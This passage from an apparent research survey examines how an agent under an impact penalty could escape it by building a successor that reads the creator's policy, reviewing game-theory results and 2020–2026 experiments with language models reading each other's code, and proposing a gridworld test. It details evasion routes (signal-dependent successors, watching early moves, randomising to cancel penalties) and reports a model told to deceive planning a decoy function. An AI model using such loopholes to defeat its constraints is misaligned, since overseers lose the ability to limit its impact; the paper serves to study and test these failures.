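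For example, suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by going to war, whoever wins. Country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A strong country 2 expects 0.7 from war, so it refuses anything less, while a weak one accepts 0.2. If country 1 thinks there is only a 20% chance that the army is strong, it does best to offer 0.2 and risk a war. If the army is strong, war follows and wastes 0.2 that the two countries could have shared.

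Country 2 could let inspectors measure its army, but they would also discover a weak point, which country 1 could then attack by surprise. Country 2 therefore keeps them out, and the war goes ahead.

A conditional device would admit the inspectors only if country 1's device had committed to an agreed split, such as 0.8 for a strong country 2, and to leaving the weak point alone. With any other device, country 1 would learn nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices, the players can reach any average payoffs they could jointly achieve, as long as no player expects less than the others could force on it without revealing their own secrets.

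The devices in this proof check the identity of the other devices, much as CliqueBot does. A second version runs the other programs instead and extends Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot. In this version a player can still gain a little by cheating, but with ε = 0.01 the gain is at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

In this second version, no program can detect how deep it is in a chain of simulations. DiGiovanni and Clifton hide the depth because a program that could detect it was being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. Cooper and colleagues take the same precaution, and the example with Alice assumes that the assistant can't react to being simulated. The designers in the red-button story lack this protection, because a helper that sees its creator's policy can tell the simulated robot from the real one.

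### When two policies look the same

The obvious remedy is to keep the successor from seeing that difference. The following argument is an inference from the definition of τ, and none of the papers above applies it to impact penalties.

Let τ(π) be the signal the successor receives when its creator follows π. Let π_R be the hypothetical policy used in the constraint, and π_wait the policy the creator actually follows.

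1. The successor acts only on its signal, so σ(π) = ρ(τ(π)) for some fixed program ρ.
2. If τ(π_R) = τ(π_wait), then σ(π_R) = ρ(τ(π_R)) = ρ(τ(π_wait)) = σ(π_wait).

The successor therefore either acts in both cases or in neither. In the example of the button five moves away, its creator incurred no penalty for building a successor that disassembled itself when the creator walked and sealed off the button otherwise. If the successor can't tell whether its creator is walking or sitting still, it has to seal off the button in the check as well, and the penalty for building it is 0.531 again.

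When the penalty covers a list of rewards, the creator's actual policy must look the same to the successor as the best policy for each reward on the list. The successor then behaves the same way whichever of these policies its creator follows. Turner's 2018 argument applies again, because a powerful successor would have to leave its creator's prospects unchanged for all the rewards at once.

In a program game, undetectable deviations undermine cooperation because one player can change its action without changing the other's response. The same fact is useful to a designer, because the check replaces the creator's policy with another and gives the right answer about the successor if the successor's behaviour doesn't change in response.

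Reducing the transparency level isn't enough, because σ may need very little information. Suppose the creator has eight equally likely policies, one of which is π_R. A signal that reveals only whether the policy is π_R removes 18% of the uncertainty. With four moves and ten turns, the creator has 4¹⁰ plans, and if they are equally likely, the same signal removes about one millionth of the uncertainty. In both cases the successor learns all it needs to defeat a penalty based on a single auxiliary reward.

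Noise alone isn't enough either. Suppose the successor in the button example misreads its creator's policy one time in twenty. If the creator walks to the button, it now gets there with probability 0.95, so its attainable value is 0.95 × 0.531 ≈ 0.505. The penalty for building the successor is about 0.027, less than half the 0.059 that the creator would incur for one step towards the button. The creator can remove even this penalty by programming the successor to press the button itself with probability 0.47, one turn before the creator would arrive, whenever it correctly sees the creator walking. This brings the average attainable value back to 0.531.

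### What the successor can still find out

A designer who relies on matching signals has to control τ, but the creator writes the successor's program and may also build its sensors. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a sealed box in which copies of two agents could inspect each other's code and report only what the agents had agreed to disclose. A creator could use a similar box to tell its successor only whether the creator was pursuing R.

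But the creator can't do this just by storing a copy of its plans in the successor. The penalty for building compares doing nothing with building the successor and then switching to R. The plans are stored during the building step, so they are the same whether or not the creator switches afterwards. By the two-line argument, the successor therefore can't use them to tell the cases apart. It needs a source of information that remains available after the switch, such as access to the creator's running code. Designers can check for such a connection more easily than they can predict what a finished successor will do.

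Even if they close it, the creator's first moves will usually reveal the policy. In the button example, the successor could do nothing on turn two and watch. If the creator steps towards the button, the successor disassembles, and otherwise it goes to work. As long as the successor isn't standing in the way, the creator still reaches the button on turn six, and the penalty is zero. With γ = 0.9, the wait reduces the value of the successor's work to the creator by a tenth. To prevent this, designers would have to stop the successor from observing the creator's movements and anything those movements affect, which is hardly possible for two robots that share a room.

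Hiding the code makes the successor's job harder when several policies begin the same way. If the routes to ten auxiliary buttons all start with the same three moves, a successor that reads its creator's code knows at once which button to leave alone, but one that only watches has to protect its creator's access to all ten for three turns. A powerful successor may not be able to do that while it works. Designers could choose auxiliary rewards whose policies begin the same way, though nobody seems to have tried it. They can also make the signals match automatically by having the check project the policy that the creator actually follows, as an inaction rollout does for an idle creator.

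Some escapes don't require the successor to read the creator's policy. If a penalty on gains counts only the creator's own options, a creator that pushes a boulder past the red button escapes the penalty. Under the stepwise baseline, a creator can sit still without penalty once its successor is finished, even if the successor can't see the creator's policy.

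## 2020–2026: experiments with learned agents that read each other's policies

To defeat a counterfactual constraint in Armstrong's way, a successor has to read its creator's policy correctly and act differently because of it, and the creator has to be able to design such a successor. People wrote the programs in the theory, including those in the replicator simulations of Duclaux and colleagues. Since 2020, researchers have tested whether trained systems can read, respond and design in this way, usually testing one or two of these abilities at a time.

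### Learning what to do with a prediction

In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) had pairs of agents learn to play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent's policy consists of four probabilities: how often it predicts the other's move before choosing its own, and how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation, after predicting defection, and after making no prediction. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot is one of these policies, so the agents could in principle learn it. Hutter capped the probability of predicting at 0.999 so that the chain of mutual predictions would end, and calculated its result with a formula. The agents therefore got perfect predictions and only had to learn how to respond to them.

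Mutual cooperation earns each agent 30 and mutual defection 10, while a lone defector gets 40 and a lone cooperator nothing. A naive learner changes its policy in whatever direction would raise its own payoff if the other's policy stayed fixed. Two naive learners ended up always defecting. Even when Hutter started them close to FairBot, their cooperation began to break down after a few hundred steps. Against an agent that copies the move it predicts, it is slightly better to cooperate unconditionally, but once a learner moves in that direction, the other can gain by defecting.

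A method called LOLA, for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", avoids this. Write V_A(θ_A, θ_B) for A's payoff when the agents' policies have parameters θ_A and θ_B, and V_B for B's payoff. A naive learner raises V_A(θ_A, θ_B). A LOLA learner raises

V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η∇V_B),

where η∇V_B is the change that A expects B to make next in order to raise V_B. This change depends on θ_A, so A can gain by making it worthwhile for B to cooperate. With η = 3, two LOLA learners averaged 29.8 after 1,000 steps, close to the 30 for full cooperation.

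Transparency helped much less in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and both lose 30 if neither swerves. A LOLA learner with η = 3 averaged 33 against one with η = 1, which got 9.8. When both used η = 3, they averaged about 21, hardly more than the 20 that naive learners average when one always swerves and the other never does.

A creator and its successor share a goal, so they should have less trouble than Hutter's agents. The creator also writes its successor's program, so it doesn't have to wait for another learner to start responding to predictions.

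### One noisy number

The neural networks in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* got less information than Hutter's agents. Each saw a single number measuring how differently the two networks behave, with random noise added.

A simple example shows why one number can be enough for cooperation. Suppose each player can either cooperate, which gives the other player 3, or defect, which gives itself 1. Each player submits a threshold, then sees the gap between the two thresholds plus noise that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. It cooperates if this number is no higher than its threshold. If both players submit 1, they always cooperate.

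Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold to 1 − x, for some small x. The gap is then x, so player 1 cooperates only if the noise is at most 1 − 2x. It defects with probability 2x and gains 2x on average. But because the players are now less similar, player 2 defects with probability x, which lowers player 1's payoff by 3x on average. Player 1 loses more than it gains, so the two thresholds are an equilibrium.

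The networks played a harder version, in which cooperating means producing one complicated pattern of outputs and defecting means producing another. Full cooperation scores −1 for each player and full defection −5. None of the 26 runs that started from random networks ended with both players above −5. Before 28 other runs, the experimenters trained each network to do well against copies of itself and randomly generated opponents. When these networks trained against each other, 26 of the 28 runs settled into partial cooperation, and the average score across all 28 was about −2.8. LOLA sometimes succeeded without this preparation, but with one group of settings only one run in five was a clear success.

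These networks learned to respond to information about another policy, although the experimenters' code extracted that information. A successor could similarly use a rough measure of how far its creator's policy was from π_R, the policy of heading for the red button, and stand aside whenever the distance was small.

Language models respond to a similarity score without special training. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it gave a score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated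 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores.

The models were worse at judging whether the score was relevant. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that it came from a particular test, such as moral dilemmas or coin tosses. The choice of test made little difference. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognized that agreement on coin tosses or die rolls is no evidence about how the other player will act, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

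In another experiment, the models themselves judged how similar they were, using each other's answers and explanations. On a very difficult exam, they rated each other as highly similar even though their answers seldom matched. A successor with this fault would respond to its beliefs about its creator's policy, but it might stand aside in the wrong cases.

### Reading code and plain English

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested more directly how well language models read programs. They showed models the code of 239 programs written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then ran the programs to get the correct answers.

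Names such as "TitForTat" could reveal the answer, so one version of the programs had the comments removed and the class names replaced, and another had almost every name scrambled. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time on the first version and 84.2% on the second. Models made more mistakes on programs that use randomness.

If the successor in the earlier example misread its creator's policy 12% of the time instead of 5%, the penalty for building would rise from 0.027 to about 0.064, slightly more than the penalty for one step towards the button. But the creator can choose a policy that is easy to recognize, and models newer than o4-mini, which dates from 2025, may make fewer errors. However, the benchmark has only one yes-or-no question about each program, and answering it is much easier than recognizing the best policy for an arbitrary reward.

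*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used strategies written as short documents in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum of money equally with the other player, the recipient, or takes all of it. A language model reads both strategies and applies the dictator's strategy to the recipient. In the first tournament, Claude Opus 4.6 made the decision for all 81 pairings of nine strategies.

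A strategy called Chivalry comes closest to what a policy-reading successor has to do. It treats each recipient as that recipient would treat somebody who always shares. To apply it, the model must work out what the recipient would do in a hypothetical game, much as PrudentBot checks what its opponent would do against DefectBot. The model's nine decisions for Chivalry all matched the decisions it made when applying each of the nine strategies to a player who always shares.

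The agreement shows the model was consistent, though it could have misread a strategy the same way twice. The prompt also told it to apply the dictator's strategy, so it didn't have to work out that the other player's policy mattered. Even so, this is a large advance on a 2013 tournament that Glass describes, in which programs received each other's source code but the top three finishers ignored it and played randomly.

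### Writing a program that reads

Designing a successor requires more than reading a policy, because the finished successor must still respond if the policy changes. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to designing such a successor. The paper points out that one neural network can't easily take another as input, because the weights may number in the billions and reordering a network's hidden units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. It therefore represents policies as code, which a language model can read.

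In Lin and colleagues' method, o4-mini reads the other agent's program and writes a response, then revises it using error messages and records of test games. In three simple games where both players receive the same payoff, the agents quickly found the best outcome. In one of these games, the best pair of actions gives each player 11 and some mismatches give each player −30. The method was much less stable in a foraging task, where two agents have to pick up each piece of food together. Scores in that task peaked at the 16th step, so Lin and colleagues kept the programs from that step.

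Despite the paper's title, the finished program doesn't receive the other agent's code when it runs. The language model corresponds to σ, and the program it writes is only σ(π) for the one policy π that it read. If designers changed the creator's policy in a simulation but left this program alone, the program couldn't respond to the difference between the two policies' code. To defeat the check by reading the policy, the language model would have to keep running and rewrite the program whenever the creator's policy changed. The test games also make it hard to tell how much the model learned from the code and how much from playing against the other agent.

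Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the finished programs access to their opponent's code. In their main experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote a program for each player, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. For each player, the model then saw the opponent's program and wrote a new one, repeating this until both had used ten programs. Some players had instructions to maximize their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped.

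The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match, before Kimi K2 had seen any of the opponent's programs, and much less after that. However, a second language model comparing the programs judged that only 9.9% of the later ones showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. Kimi K2 was reading the opponent's old code between matches and building its conclusions into the new program, so the new program had less need to read the opponent's code while it ran.

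For example, one player in a race to collect coins on a grid was a model instructed to deceive. The model worked out the opponent's rule for choosing a coin and copied it into its own program to predict the opponent's next step. It planned to hide the prediction behind a decoy function called `naive_greedy_move`, but the finished program leaves out the decoy. The program receives the opponent's current code but never reads it, so if the opponent had changed its rule for that match, the program would have kept predicting from the old one.

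In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to compare the two players' code and cooperate with similar programs. The two programs in each pair were written independently. Over ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. Of these studies, this one comes closest to having a model design a policy-reading successor, but the instructions described the method and suggested starting with cooperation and falling back on tit for tat. Programs that followed those suggestions could have cooperated just as often without reading any code. Games against deliberately different programs would help to show whether reading the code made a difference.

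### A small experiment that would join the pieces

None of these studies put an agent under an impact penalty or a shutdown rule and let it build a successor that could read its policy. The gridworld tests of impact penalties did not let agents build anything. The experiment proposed below, based on Armstrong's construction, would combine a penalty with a successor that can read the agent's policy.

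A creator stands in a corridor with a red button five moves to its right. Each turn it can step left, step right or wait. On the first turn only, it can instead build a successor next to a blue button. The rules are:

- Only the successor can press the blue button, and it can do so from turn two. This earns the creator a reward of 1 and locks the red button before the creator can move that turn.
- Only the creator can press the red button, which it does by reaching it. The one auxiliary reward, R, pays 1 for this.
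- The episode ends after turn six.

Let γ = 0.9, and use Turner's original penalty with the stepwise baseline and a weight of 2. If the creator waits on turn one and then walks, it reaches the red button on turn six, so Q_R(s, ∅) ≈ 0.531. Suppose the successor receives the creator's whole plan and responds only to whether the plan leads to the red button. It can then have four different programs:

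| Successor's program | Penalty for building, before weighting | Best total for the creator |
|---|---|---|
| Never press blue | 0 | 0 |
| Always press blue | 0.531 | −0.15 |
| Press blue only if the creator is heading for red | 0.531 | −0.15 |
| Press blue unless the creator is heading for red | 0 | 0.81 |

The creator gains by building only if it chooses the last program. It has just 3⁵ = 243 possible plans for turns two to six, which is few enough to calculate every penalty exactly.

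Experimenters would then vary what the successor can see. If it sees only the creator's moves, it has to watch turn two before it presses the button on turn three, and the best total falls to 0.73. If it sees nothing, no program makes building worthwhile, and the best total is zero. Experimenters should also run the experiment without the penalty. Always pressing the blue button is then as good as pressing it conditionally, so a creator that writes conditional programs only when the penalty applies is probably responding to the penalty.

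A reinforcement learner could first choose from the four programs, to test whether it finds the loophole through ordinary training. A language model could then write the successor's code, given the rules and the penalty but no hint about the loophole. To test the successor, experimenters would run the same code with different creator plans and record how it classifies each plan and whether it presses the button. If it classifies a plan wrongly, it has failed at reading. If it classifies the plan correctly but presses the button anyway, it has failed to respond. If its code contains no condition on the creator's plan, the creator has failed at design.

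A language model might have seen Armstrong's posts in training, so the experimenters should also disguise the story, for example as a problem about factory valves. With one auxiliary reward, the experiment would show only whether an agent finds a known loophole. Adding more rewards, with different routes to each, would show how quickly the loophole becomes harder to find and whether it eventually closes.
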